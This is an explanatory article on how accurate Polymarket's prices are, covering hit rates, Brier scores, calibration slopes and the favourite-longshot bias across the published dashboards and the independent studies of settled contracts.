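# How accurate Polymarket's prices are across all its markets

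## How is forecast accuracy measured, and what does Polymarket report about itself?

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. It opened in 2020 and runs on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can inspect its trading record. Users bet on ball games, the price of bitcoin, elections, central bank decisions, film awards and the weather. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a policy brief by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, counted 435,672 yes/no questions settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026.

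Polymarket's prices run from 0 to 100 cents, and journalists, investors and Polymarket itself quote them as probabilities. Shayne Coplan, the chief executive, has called the market the most accurate thing available. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, examines that claim. Judging it requires first deciding what accuracy means for a forecast like 65%, and the common measures can give opposite results for the same set of forecasts.

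### How a contract trades and settles

A contract is one yes/no question, such as whether a named candidate will win a primary. The contracts on rival answers to a broader question, such as who will win that primary, form an event group. According to Polymarket's documentation, one dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share. At settlement, the winning share pays a dollar and the losing share pays nothing. Until then, holders can sell their shares to other users, and Polymarket does not take the other side of the bet.

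A new contract has no price until two orders match. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, their combined dollar creates one Yes share and one No share. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 60% then expects to gain by buying Yes at 60 cents, and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until the money on the two sides balances, which is why people read the price as a probability. If traders are informed and have enough money, there is reason to expect prices near the true chances, but that has to be checked against outcomes.

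Polymarket explains that its site shows the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The displayed number is therefore often not a price at which anyone can trade. If buyers offer 34 cents and sellers ask 40, for example, the site shows 37%. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, however old that trade is.

Polymarket's accuracy figures count the horizon (the time between recording a price and the end of the contract) back from settlement, not from the event. A contract can keep trading after the event is over because settlement takes time. Someone proposes the outcome and posts a bond, other people then have a period to object, and if they do, the dispute is resolved through an outside system called UMA.

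### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

One result can't show whether a probability was right. In August 2026, both Polymarket and its rival Kalshi gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin primary, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket deleted a post putting her chance at 96%, and that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told critics that 95% still left the underdog about one chance in 20. That is correct, but the same defence could be made after any upset at any price below 100 cents, so testing whether prices are accurate requires a large number of contracts.

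Take ten contracts that each trade at 70 cents, and suppose seven settle Yes.

- The hit rate is the share of contracts in which the side above 50 cents won. Here it is 70%. Polymarket calls this figure accuracy.
- Calibration is the match between prices and frequencies. Contracts at 70 cents paid out 70% of the time, so these prices are perfectly calibrated.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the price and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Seven contracts have a gap of 0.3 and three have a gap of 0.7, which gives (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Lower is better.

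If the same ten contracts had traded at 90 cents, with the same results, the hit rate would still be 70%, but the calibration would be off by 20 points and the Brier score would rise to 0.25. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets the same score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls this forecaster a "fence-sitter".

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting their honest probabilities. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that scores forecasts on Polymarket questions, gives the expected score for a forecast p of an event whose true chance is q as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast. Even an exactly right forecast scores 0.21 on average for an event with a 70% chance, compared with 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. A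 low score can therefore come from good forecasting or from easy questions.

### Separating skill from easy questions

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the forecasts into bands by price. For the calibration error, take the gap between each band's average price and the share of its contracts that settled Yes, square it, and average over all contracts. Discrimination uses a different gap, between each band's Yes share and the base rate, which is the Yes share of the whole sample. It measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (Statisticians call this term resolution, which is also Polymarket's word for settlement.) Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the questions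 alone and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them settle Yes. In symbols, for N forecasts in bands of size nₖ, with average price p̄ₖ, Yes share ōₖ and overall base rate ō:

B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The equation is exact when every forecast in a band has the same value. Suppose 50 contracts trade at 90 cents and 45 of them settle Yes, while another 50 trade at 10 cents and 5 settle Yes. The base rate is 50%, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The calibration error is zero because each band's Yes share matches its price. Each share is 0.4 from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16, and the score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Forecasting 50% for every contract would score 0.25, so the improvement comes entirely from discrimination.

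A forecaster who knows nothing about the 20 candidates for an award might price each at 5%. One candidate wins and 19 lose, so the 5-cent contracts pay out exactly 5% of the time and her calibration is perfect. The favoured side, No, is right in 19 of the 20 contracts, so her hit rate is 95%. Her Brier score is (19 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 20 = 0.0475. Her discrimination is zero, and the whole score is base-rate uncertainty, 0.05 × 0.95.

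A colleague who knows the field well might rule out 18 candidates and put the remaining two at 60% and 40%. If those odds are right, his Brier score averages 0.024, half of hers. His hit rate averages 96%, only one percentage point higher than hers, even though he knows much more about the award.

For this reason Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, a report from a rival platform, treats Brier scores as meaningful only for comparing forecasters, but calibration as meaningful for a single platform. The point about Brier scores is sound, but calibration isn't enough by itself either, because the ignorant forecaster above was perfectly calibrated. A common remedy is the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a simple reference forecast. If the reference is the base rate, the ignorant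 forecaster's skill score is zero.

### The published figures

Alex McCullough, a data scientist in New York, produced much of what the public knows about Polymarket's accuracy. He built two dashboards on Dune, a site for analysing blockchain records, first one for hit rates and later one for Brier scores. Forecasting Impact's podcast episode *Prediction Markets with Alex McCullough* describes the dashboards as widely referenced. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) and ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* reported the early results. In October 2025 McCullough published a post on Brier scores, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* summarised it enthusiastically.

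Polymarket also has its own accuracy page, *How accurate is Polymarket?*, but the figures below come from unofficial copies on other websites. One copy, dated 1 February 2026, credits McCullough's dashboards. Another is dated 8 August 2026, and a third, dated 23 August, has identical numbers.

| Source | 4 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 week | 1 month | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, March 2025 (CoinDesk, ForkLog) | 94.1% | – | – | – | about 90% | – |
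| Post, October 2025 (Marginal Revolution) | – | – | – | – | – | 0.0581 at 12 hours |
| Copy of accuracy page, 1 February 2026 | 95.4% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 91.9% | – |
| Copy of accuracy page, 8 August 2026 | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 0.0627, horizon not stated |

The percentages are hit rates. The October score covers about 90,000 predictions. The August copy also reports that 73.8% of contracts settled No. Its methods note lists when Polymarket recorded prices and defines the two measures, but doesn't give a sample size or mention any exclusions.

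Between February and August, the share of misses one day ahead fell from 11.8% to 3.7%, while the share a month ahead rose from 8.1% to 9.9%. A change in the mix of contracts or in the method seems a more likely explanation than a change in traders' skill, but nobody outside Polymarket can tell without the sample sizes.

The August figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If prices are calibrated, a contract whose weaker side is priced at m goes against the favourite with probability m and adds m(1 − m) to the expected Brier score. Since m is never above one half, the average Brier score must lie between half the miss rate and the full miss rate. The August miss rate at twelve hours is 3.1%, which implies a Brier score between about 0.016 and 0.031, but the published score is 0.0627. Of the five horizons, only the month, with a miss rate of 9.9%, is consistent with a score that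 high. The 0.0627 may therefore describe prices a month ahead, or it may come from a different set of contracts than the hit rates do. Otherwise, the prices must be much less calibrated than the page's claim of close alignment suggests. The February hit rate at twelve hours, 89.4%, is consistent with the previous October's Brier score of 0.0581.

### Prices above 90% and below 10%

According to CoinDesk, McCullough's 2025 analysis left out contracts priced above 90 cents or below 10 cents when the result was already public and only settlement remained. Once a match is over, the winning side trades at about 99 cents until the contract settles. Counting such prices as forecasts, when they reflect a known result, would make the market look more accurate than it is, especially at the four-hour horizon.

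It is less clear how many extreme prices McCullough removed, but his numbers fit better if he removed them only where the result was already known. If he had removed every price that was extreme at the moment of scoring, the favourite in each remaining contract would have cost at most 90 cents and, with calibrated prices, would be expected to win at most 90% of the time. A hit rate of 94.1% would then require luck or badly miscalibrated prices. His examples of easy contracts, discussed below, also concern candidates with almost no chance of winning, whose prices such a filter would have removed.

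*Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, an analysis of blockchain records, gives an idea of the stricter filter's effect. It covers contracts settled from January 2022 to February 2026, using prices from the day before settlement. Among contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents, the hit rate ranged from 68% to 88% depending on category and type. The source is an unsigned web page, so it deserves some caution, but its results are below the 90% ceiling, as they should be.

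The missing detail about exclusions matters a good deal for the 98.6% figure from August 2026. If the sample includes contracts whose events had already ended, the figure partly measures how well traders follow the news rather than how well they forecast.

### Why distant forecasts can look better

Forecasts should improve as the event gets closer, but in the February copy the hit rate falls from 91.9% a month ahead to 88.2% a day ahead. McCullough had explained this in a 2025 interview with Polymarket's blog, saying that contracts that run for months include many outcomes nobody expects. His example was a contract on Gavin Newsom becoming president in the 2024 election, which had $54 million in volume (the total money traded) and was always going to settle No. ForkLog's account of the interview adds that Polymarket listed 17 candidates in that race, including Kanye West, when only Donald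 Trump and Kamala Harris had a real chance.

A forecaster who answers No to all 17 is right 16 times, a hit rate of 94.1%. Coincidentally, the dashboard showed the same hit rate for all of Polymarket four hours before settlement.

Many of the contracts in the one-day figure are not in the one-month figure. A contract on tonight's basketball game, for example, may not have existed a month earlier. As the horizon lengthens, short-lived and evenly matched questions drop out, while those with long lists of candidates remain. Any change in accuracy across the five horizons therefore reflects both changes in traders' forecasts and changes in which questions are included. Following the same set of contracts through every horizon would separate the two effects.

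### Polymarket against simple forecasts

A forecaster who always answered No would be right about 73.8% of the time, since that share of contracts settled No. Polymarket's August accuracy figures are well above that, at 90.1% a month ahead and 98.6% four hours ahead. The comparison is rough because the copied page gives 73.8% as the share of all contracts, and the scored sample may differ, particularly at a month.

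Always answering No gets a Brier score of 1 on every question that resolves Yes and averages 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting the base rate, 26.2%, scores 0.262 × 0.738, or about 0.193. Polymarket's 0.0627 gives it a skill score of about 0.68 relative to the base-rate forecast, so its prices carry a lot of information about individual questions.

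But the size of the advantage depends on the sample. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) sampled 3,000 settled Polymarket questions to test language models. Among those that settled from the end of June 2025 onward, Yes and No outcomes were more evenly balanced, so the base-rate forecast scored 0.216. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, used daily prices for 188,509 contracts and found a skill score of only 0.398, with 0.264 in sports and 0.565 in politics. Part of the gap from 0.68 is probably due to the thesis using prices from across the life of each contract.

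McCullough's scores by volume also need to be compared with a base rate. Twelve hours before settlement, he found a Brier score of 0.0256 for contracts with more than $1 million in volume, against 0.0581 for all contracts, and even thinly traded contracts scored below 0.1. Marginal Revolution thought it hard to overstate how impressive the result for the largest contracts was. That may be right, but without the base rate among those contracts, we can't tell how much of the low score is skill. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each of 38 candidates an equal chance would also score 0.0256, and the Newsom contract shows that hopeless candidates can attract tens of millions of dollars. The large contracts also scored better one day before settlement, at 0.0159, than at twelve hours, which suggests that the sample changes between the two times.

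### The comparison with sports betting lines

In the October 2025 post, McCullough called a Brier score below 0.125 good and one below 0.1 great. He compared Polymarket's score of 0.0581 with those of sports betting lines, which he put at 0.18 to 0.22. A reader might conclude from these numbers that Polymarket forecasts about three times as well as bookmakers.

Comparing Polymarket's overall score with the score for betting lines on games doesn't show which is more accurate. In most games, each team has a fair chance of winning, so the base-rate uncertainty is close to the maximum of 0.25. Polymarket's overall score averages such games with thousands of contracts on candidates who cannot win, which are easier to predict. A fair comparison would use Polymarket's and bookmakers' prices for the same games.

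The Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* provides half of that comparison. It followed 1,019 NBA basketball games from the 2025–26 season. The Brier score was 0.216 five days before the game and 0.199 an hour before it, within the range that McCullough gave for betting lines. The hit rate rose only from about 66% to 68%, yet basketball had the best calibration of the four domains. US election contracts had a Brier score of about 0.02 and hit rates between 94% and 99%, but larger calibration errors. Most of the roughly tenfold difference in Brier scores comes from differences in the questions, so the lower score alone doesn't show that elections were forecast better.

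McCullough considered head-to-head sports the clearer test of forecasting because these contracts have few extreme outcomes. In the 2025 analysis, he found a hit rate of about 80% for them, which is higher than the 68% for basketball an hour before the start. His figures improved as events unfolded, so prices recorded during play may explain part of the gap.

Marginal Revolution's comparison with weather forecasts has a similar weakness. It gave a score of 0.05 to 0.12 for a state-of-the-art forecast of rain twelve hours ahead, but the score depends partly on how often it rains. A forecaster in a desert can get a very low score by always predicting no rain.

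### Prices that run slightly high

McCullough's dashboards also showed that traders typically overestimate the probability of an event by one or two percentage points, according to ForkLog's account of his interview. In almost all of the 20 five-point price bands in the October 2025 data, the average price was also slightly above the share of contracts that paid out.

CoinDesk listed several possible causes from McCullough's research, including a tendency to say yes (acquiescence bias), herd behaviour, low liquidity (which lets small trades move the price), and a taste for risky bets. Marginal Revolution added the difficulty of betting against an outcome and quirks in the market's design. These explanations are only suggestions, and McCullough acknowledged that he had very little data in some segments.

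The error barely changes the Brier score. A uniform excess of two points adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to a score of 0.0581. It can matter much more to a buyer, depending on the price. Overpaying by two cents is minor on a 60-cent share, but someone who pays 5 cents for a share worth 3 has overpaid by two-thirds. Economists call the overpricing of unlikely outcomes, together with the underpricing of likely ones, the favourite-longshot bias.

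## Do independent studies find that prices match how often events happen?

Independent studies find that Polymarket's prices match how often events happen to within a few percentage points when all subjects are combined. The match is less close within individual subjects, and in politics favourites win more often than their prices imply. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, when several researchers tested large samples of settled contracts.

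### A million forecasts on four platforms

The largest test appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. Justin Dickerson and colleagues on Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what later happened. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the data span ten years and twelve subjects, with forecasts looking from a few hours to several years ahead. They come from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (where users bet play money) and Metaculus (where users submit probabilities instead of trading).

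Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to a paper's abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The abstract says this pattern held across platforms, so it presumably held on Polymarket too, but the abstract gives no separate figure for any platform.

The agreement was worse in some important subjects. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of election events. Such errors can cancel out when subjects are combined. If contracts at 70 cents paid out 60% of the time in one subject and 80% in another of the same size, they would pay out 70% of the time overall, matching their price. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) suggests that this can also happen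 within a single subject, because cheap and expensive temperature contracts can be wrong in opposite directions.

An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract claims only that the forecasts contain meaningful information, and calibration alone isn't enough to support even that claim.

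### Calibration without information

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard". In his example, one market prices every team in a league at 50 cents. Like the forecaster who gave 20 award candidates 5% each, it is well calibrated but uninformative. A second market prices one team in each game at a dollar, and that team wins 99% of the time. The second market is slightly less well calibrated, because a dollar price implies certainty, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01 compared with 0.25.

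Decker is right about this, and the results in PNAS only partly address his point. According to NEWSru.co.il, forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen. Decker's first market has no such improvement, so the prices on these platforms do contain information, though this doesn't establish how much.

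For Polymarket alone, the skill score of 0.398 in *The Price is (Almost) Right* addresses this point more directly, since Decker's first market would score zero. Decker also compared prediction markets with alternative forecasts himself, and the markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds. In geopolitics, the alternatives included ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. He concedes that without the markets, people might have relied on other forecasts.

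### The calibration slope

Tables of price bands show where prices are wrong, but they are hard to compare across dozens of subjects and horizons. So *The Price is (Almost) Right* and the other large Polymarket study, discussed below, reduce each table to two numbers.

Both numbers depend on odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A price of 80 cents corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is zero at 50 cents, 1.39 at 80 cents and −1.39 at 20 cents, so it treats Yes and No symmetrically. If p is the price and P is the probability that a contract at that price settles Yes, the model is:

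ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

A logistic regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the outcomes. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. The intercept, a, moves all the probabilities up or down together, so prices that are generally a point or two too high would give a slightly negative a. When a is near zero, a slope, b, above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. Statisticians call this underconfidence. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

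When the intercept a is zero, the correction raises the odds to the power b. The thesis fitted the model to 1,875,570 daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025 and found a slope b of 1.112. If the intercept is negligible, a 70-cent contract at that slope has a 72% chance of paying out, a 90-cent contract 92% and a 10-cent contract 8%. These errors of about two points are too small to matter to most people reading a headline, but someone who buys at 10 cents pays about 25% more than the contract is worth.

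The thesis reports larger errors at longer horizons and the same direction of error in every subject. The claim about direction may be too broad, because *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that buyers of cheap shares in sports made a profit. If those long shots had been overpriced, the buyers would have lost money.

### Political prices sit too close to 50%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the same model to individual trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The Polymarket data cover 289 million trades in 218,000 settled contracts. Le left out trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents and sorted the contracts by the words in their titles. Three subjects, with about 125,000 contracts in total, had enough to compare with Kalshi. The table gives their slopes on Polymarket. It omits the last three hours before a contract closed because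 Polymarket's trade times are uncertain by about that much.

| Time to close | Politics | Sports | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 hours | 1.51 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 6–12 hours | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 24–48 hours | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.67 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Over 1 month | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Average | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

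If we use the average slope for political markets and again assume no intercept, a 70-cent contract has a 77% chance of paying out and a 90-cent contract has a 96% chance. In sports and crypto, a 70-cent contract has a 71% chance, so the price is nearly right.

Unlike in the thesis, the error here doesn't grow steadily with the horizon. The slope is clearly highest beyond a month only in sports, and in politics it is lowest at that horizon. Le's price filter may be one reason. Many hopeless candidates trade below 5 cents months before an election, and the filter leaves them out, which removes some of the long shots most likely to be overpriced. The value of 2.08 also calls for caution, because Le thinks it reflects a cluster of contracts on the 2024 US election whose trading peaked in that window.

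On Kalshi, the average political slope over the same horizons was higher, at 1.61. Between two days and a month before closing it was 1.83, which in Le's example turns a price of 70 cents into a chance of 83%. That conversion shouldn't be applied to Polymarket. Kalshi's weather prices erred in the opposite direction, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97 in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast. Le found too few weather contracts on Polymarket to repeat the test there. Trade size also mattered on Kalshi, where the slope for political trades was 1.74 for more than 100 shares and 1.19 for single shares. The gap on Polymarket was smaller and could easily be zero.

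Polymarket's published hit rates cover different contracts at different horizons. To avoid this problem in his own data, Le also followed 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded in each of four broad periods, from more than a month ahead to the final day. Political prices were underconfident in every period, with slopes between 1.24 and 1.63, so a changing mix of contracts doesn't explain that result. The crypto and weather slopes became erratic, since few such contracts last for months.

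The Laidlaw Scholars Network analysis supports the political finding on Polymarket with a much smaller sample, and also tracks the same events over time. In 95 US election events, the average gap between price and frequency fell from 6.8 percentage points five months ahead to 3.3 points on the last day, but the slope was still clearly above 1 near settlement. Prices for film awards were moderately underconfident. The slopes for basketball and economic releases were statistically indistinguishable from 1. For economic releases, the average gap was about 2.3 points both a week and an hour ahead, so traders seem to have had most of the useful information a week ahead.

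A high slope means that favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. The finding in PNAS that platforms underestimate elections concerns a general tilt towards No, so these results don't quite confirm it, though both can be true.

Le suggests that people with strong political convictions bet against each other and keep prices near the middle, but he acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. Chance may also play a part. When one party wins most of the close states on the same night, as the Republicans did in 2024, many contracts priced around 60 cents can pay out together, which raises the slope even though traders may have made only one mistake, about the national vote. Electoral College contracts on Kalshi had very high slopes, from 1.53 to 2.87. But contracts on governors and on the mayor of New York were underconfident too, so the 2024 presidential result can't be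 the whole explanation.

### Contracts with deadlines

Many Polymarket contracts pay out if an event happens by a certain date, and the same event often has contracts with several dates. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls such a set a deadline ladder. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 contracts on a strike were trading, with different deadlines. The one for 28 February cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March 63 cents and the one for 31 December 75 cents, so traders thought a strike was unlikely that week but likely by the end of the year.

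The strike caused 18 of the 25 contracts to settle Yes, but only eight of those had traded above 50 cents. The remaining seven contracts had earlier deadlines, traded below 50 cents and settled No. Prices were on the correct side of 50 cents for 15 of the 25, a hit rate of 60%. Recall, the share of contracts settling Yes that had traded at 50 cents or more beforehand, was only 44%. Fan and colleagues consider recall the better test of a warning.

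They applied this test to 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. They used the most heavily traded contract on each event and counted days back from the first news report. One day ahead, 56% of the contracts then trading stood at 50 cents or more, compared with 100% for 51 scheduled central bank decisions. Seven days ahead, the shares were 43% for the geopolitical events and 98% for the central bank decisions. Prices also varied widely by type of geopolitical event. The median price one day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires.

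Low recall doesn't show that the prices were miscalibrated. If 100 contracts trade at 30 cents and 30 of them settle Yes, the prices are perfectly calibrated, but recall is zero because none was above 50 cents. Dickerson and colleagues found that prices on conflicts were too high on average, but such prices can still be below 50 cents before most of the events that happen. The 56% shows how hard these events are to foresee, and that a high overall hit rate is of little use to a reader who wants warning of them.

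Fan and colleagues then separated what each ladder says about whether an event will happen from what it says about when. The price for the last deadline gives the chance that the event happens at all, which is 75% in the Iran example. Dividing the 20% chance that it happens by 28 February by that 75% gives about 27%, the chance that it comes by then if it comes at all. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Because the two probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so the score splits exactly into a part for whether and a part for when. Over 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen, compared with the base rate. They added only 0.04 bits about when, compared with spreading the same probability evenly over the remaining days, and that gain is small enough that it could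 be zero.

A high price doesn't necessarily mean that an event is imminent, because the price covers the whole period up to the contract's deadline. Fan and colleagues tested how well prices forecast whether an event would happen within the next seven days, as it did after 3.9% of the readings. The price of the contract with the nearest deadline at least a week away had a Brier score of 0.062 (lower is better). Giving every case a 3.9% chance would have scored better, at about 0.038. The contract's deadline can be well beyond the seven days, which explains the poor score. When the researchers estimated the seven-day chance from the whole ladder of contracts with different deadlines, the score improved to 0.033, slightly better than using the base rate.

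### How the choice of contracts changes the score

Brier scores for Polymarket range from about 0.02 to 0.2, depending on which contracts the analyst includes. In April 2026 a newsletter writer who covers prediction markets posted an analysis of 7,661 settled contracts. Their score was 0.025, less than half the 0.0581 that Alex McCullough had found for all contracts twelve hours ahead. The sample was under 2% of the contracts that had settled by then. It left out questions with several possible answers and contracts without a usable price history, and only about 2,000 contracts had enough history to compare scores at different times ahead.

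A score of 0.025 requires very lopsided prices. If those prices were calibrated, the less likely side of a contract cost between 2.5 and 5 cents on average. The Kalshi trades that Le scored were all priced between 5 and 95 cents, and their Brier scores were 0.119 in politics and 0.185 in sports. Politics had the best Brier score of Le's six subjects despite having by far the worst calibration, because its prices did so well at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

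In the newsletter writer's most striking result, contracts priced at around 70 cents settled Yes 96.5% of the time. There were only 29 of these contracts, and the writer said the result could be noise. If the contracts were independent and each had a true 70% chance, a Yes rate at least that high would occur in about one in 2,300 samples. The way the sample was put together, or links between the contracts, seems a more likely explanation than chance.

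A reader found a more basic fault in the comparison. The analysis used the midpoint of each price band as the expected share of Yes outcomes, when it should have used the average price of the contracts in the band. For example, the band from 0 to 5 cents has a midpoint of 2.5 cents. If nine in ten contracts in that band cost half a cent and the tenth costs 4.5 cents, the average price is 0.9 cents. Perfectly calibrated contracts would then settle Yes 0.9% of the time, and comparing that with 2.5% would make long shots look badly overpriced. The same mistake makes favourites look underpriced at the other end of the scale, so the analysis can show a favourite-longshot bias even when prices are accurate.

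### Linked contracts and disputed settlements

Large samples of contracts contain far fewer separate events. If one candidate wins a primary, all the others lose, and one strike settled 18 contracts on Iran. Treating each contract as an independent test makes the results look more certain than they are. The usual remedy is to draw whole event groups at random repeatedly and measure how much the estimate varies. When *The Price is (Almost) Right* did this, the overall bias remained, but the results for two horizons were no longer statistically significant.

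Le found that grouping individual Kalshi trades by event made the standard errors roughly 50 times larger. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, 2,500 trades provided about as much information as one independent observation. He regards the intervals for Polymarket as only indicative because Polymarket's event groups are harder to identify. Grouping by event may still leave the standard errors too small, because separate groups can depend on the same national election or war. For example, the 338 ladders that Fan and colleagues collected came from just 45 conflicts or similar storylines.

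Calibration studies count an event as having happened if Polymarket settled the contract Yes. When someone disputes a proposed settlement, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and their reading of the rules may lead them to a different answer from what most people would say happened. Traders who foresee such a ruling will bet on it, so a price can forecast the settlement well even when it is a poor forecast of the event.

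Fan and colleagues dated their geopolitical events from news reports, and the outcomes those dates implied matched Polymarket's rulings for 98% of the contracts. But they had chosen events that a single report could settle and had dropped cases where the dates conflicted with the market, so the agreement is probably lower for vaguely worded questions. Even rare unexpected rulings can distort a study's results. If 1% of the contracts trading at 95 cents unexpectedly settled No because of a disputed reading of the rules, the share paying out would fall by about one percentage point, which is as large as some of the pricing errors these studies try to measure.

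## Do unlikely outcomes and thinly traded markets have worse prices?

Buyers of Polymarket shares priced below 10 cents have lost a good part of their money, although on average those prices were wrong by only a fraction of a percentage point. The effect of thin trading is harder to judge because heavily traded contracts also differ from the rest in how hard they are to forecast.

### Three ways to average the same purchases

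The main evidence on cheap shares comes from *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, by Marcos Cardozo and José Ignacio Rivero-Wildemauwe of the Universidad Católica del Uruguay. They used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts, from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a settled contract, they calculated the return the buyer would have earned by holding the share until settlement. An 8-cent share returns 1,150% if it wins and −100% if it loses. They called purchases below 10 cents long shots and purchases at 90 cents or more favourites, for both Yes and No shares.

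| What counts equally | Long shots | 95% interval | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.35% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event group | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

The first row gives every contract equal weight, whether it had $50 or $5 million of cheap purchases. The second row pools all the purchases, so contracts count in proportion to the money spent on them. A few big events dominate that figure, which makes its interval wide enough to include zero. The third row pools purchases within each event group and then averages the groups, so an award with 40 candidates counts once.

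The average return on long shots depends on how the contracts are weighted. Fewer than 1% of event groups contain 26 or more contracts, but those groups hold 15% of the contracts with long-shot purchases, and long shots in them lost 34% on average. Counting each event group once, instead of each contract once, reduces their influence and raises the overall return by about 10 points. Buyers spent most heavily on long shots in event groups with poor returns, so weighting the groups by spending lowers the return by 23 points.

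The losses don't grow steadily with the size of the group, and the two smaller figures in the table are sensitive to how long shots and the sample are defined. Counting everything below 20 cents as a long shot turns the 4.1% gain by event group into a 4.9% loss. Leaving out contracts scheduled to close after late December 2025 turns the 6.3% loss by contract into a 30.7% gain. The loss by dollar remains a loss under both changes, at 8.9% and 24.4%.

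### Large losses from small errors

Readers who treat a price as a probability need the error in percentage points, not the return, and the two can have opposite signs. With each contract counted equally, long shots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though their average return was negative.

For example, suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a true chance of 0.5%, so the error is −0.5 points and the buyer can expect to lose 50%. Another costs 8 cents and has a true chance of 9%, so the error is +1 point and the expected return is +12.5%. The average error is +0.25 points, but the average return is −18.75%, because return is the error divided by the price, which magnifies errors on the cheapest shares.

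Buyers of long shots paid an average of 1.17 cents per share, so an error of only −0.23 points lost them nearly a fifth of their money.

Measured in percentage points, the prices of unlikely outcomes are among the most accurate on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found much larger errors in the middle of the price range. Shares bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and shares bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. These errors are in the same direction as the underconfidence in the Princeton thesis, but several times larger. The thesis used daily prices, which gave contracts that ran for months more influence on its result, and this may explain part of the difference.

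### Results by subject

The table shows returns under the two main weightings. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Subject | Long shots, by contract | Long shots, by dollar | Favourites, by contract | Favourites, by dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Sports | +2.4%* | +18.1%* | −0.23% | +0.14%* |
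| Finance | −2.6%* | −72.4% | +0.09%* | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03%* |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8%* | +0.74% | +0.83% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9%* | +0.82% | +0.85% |

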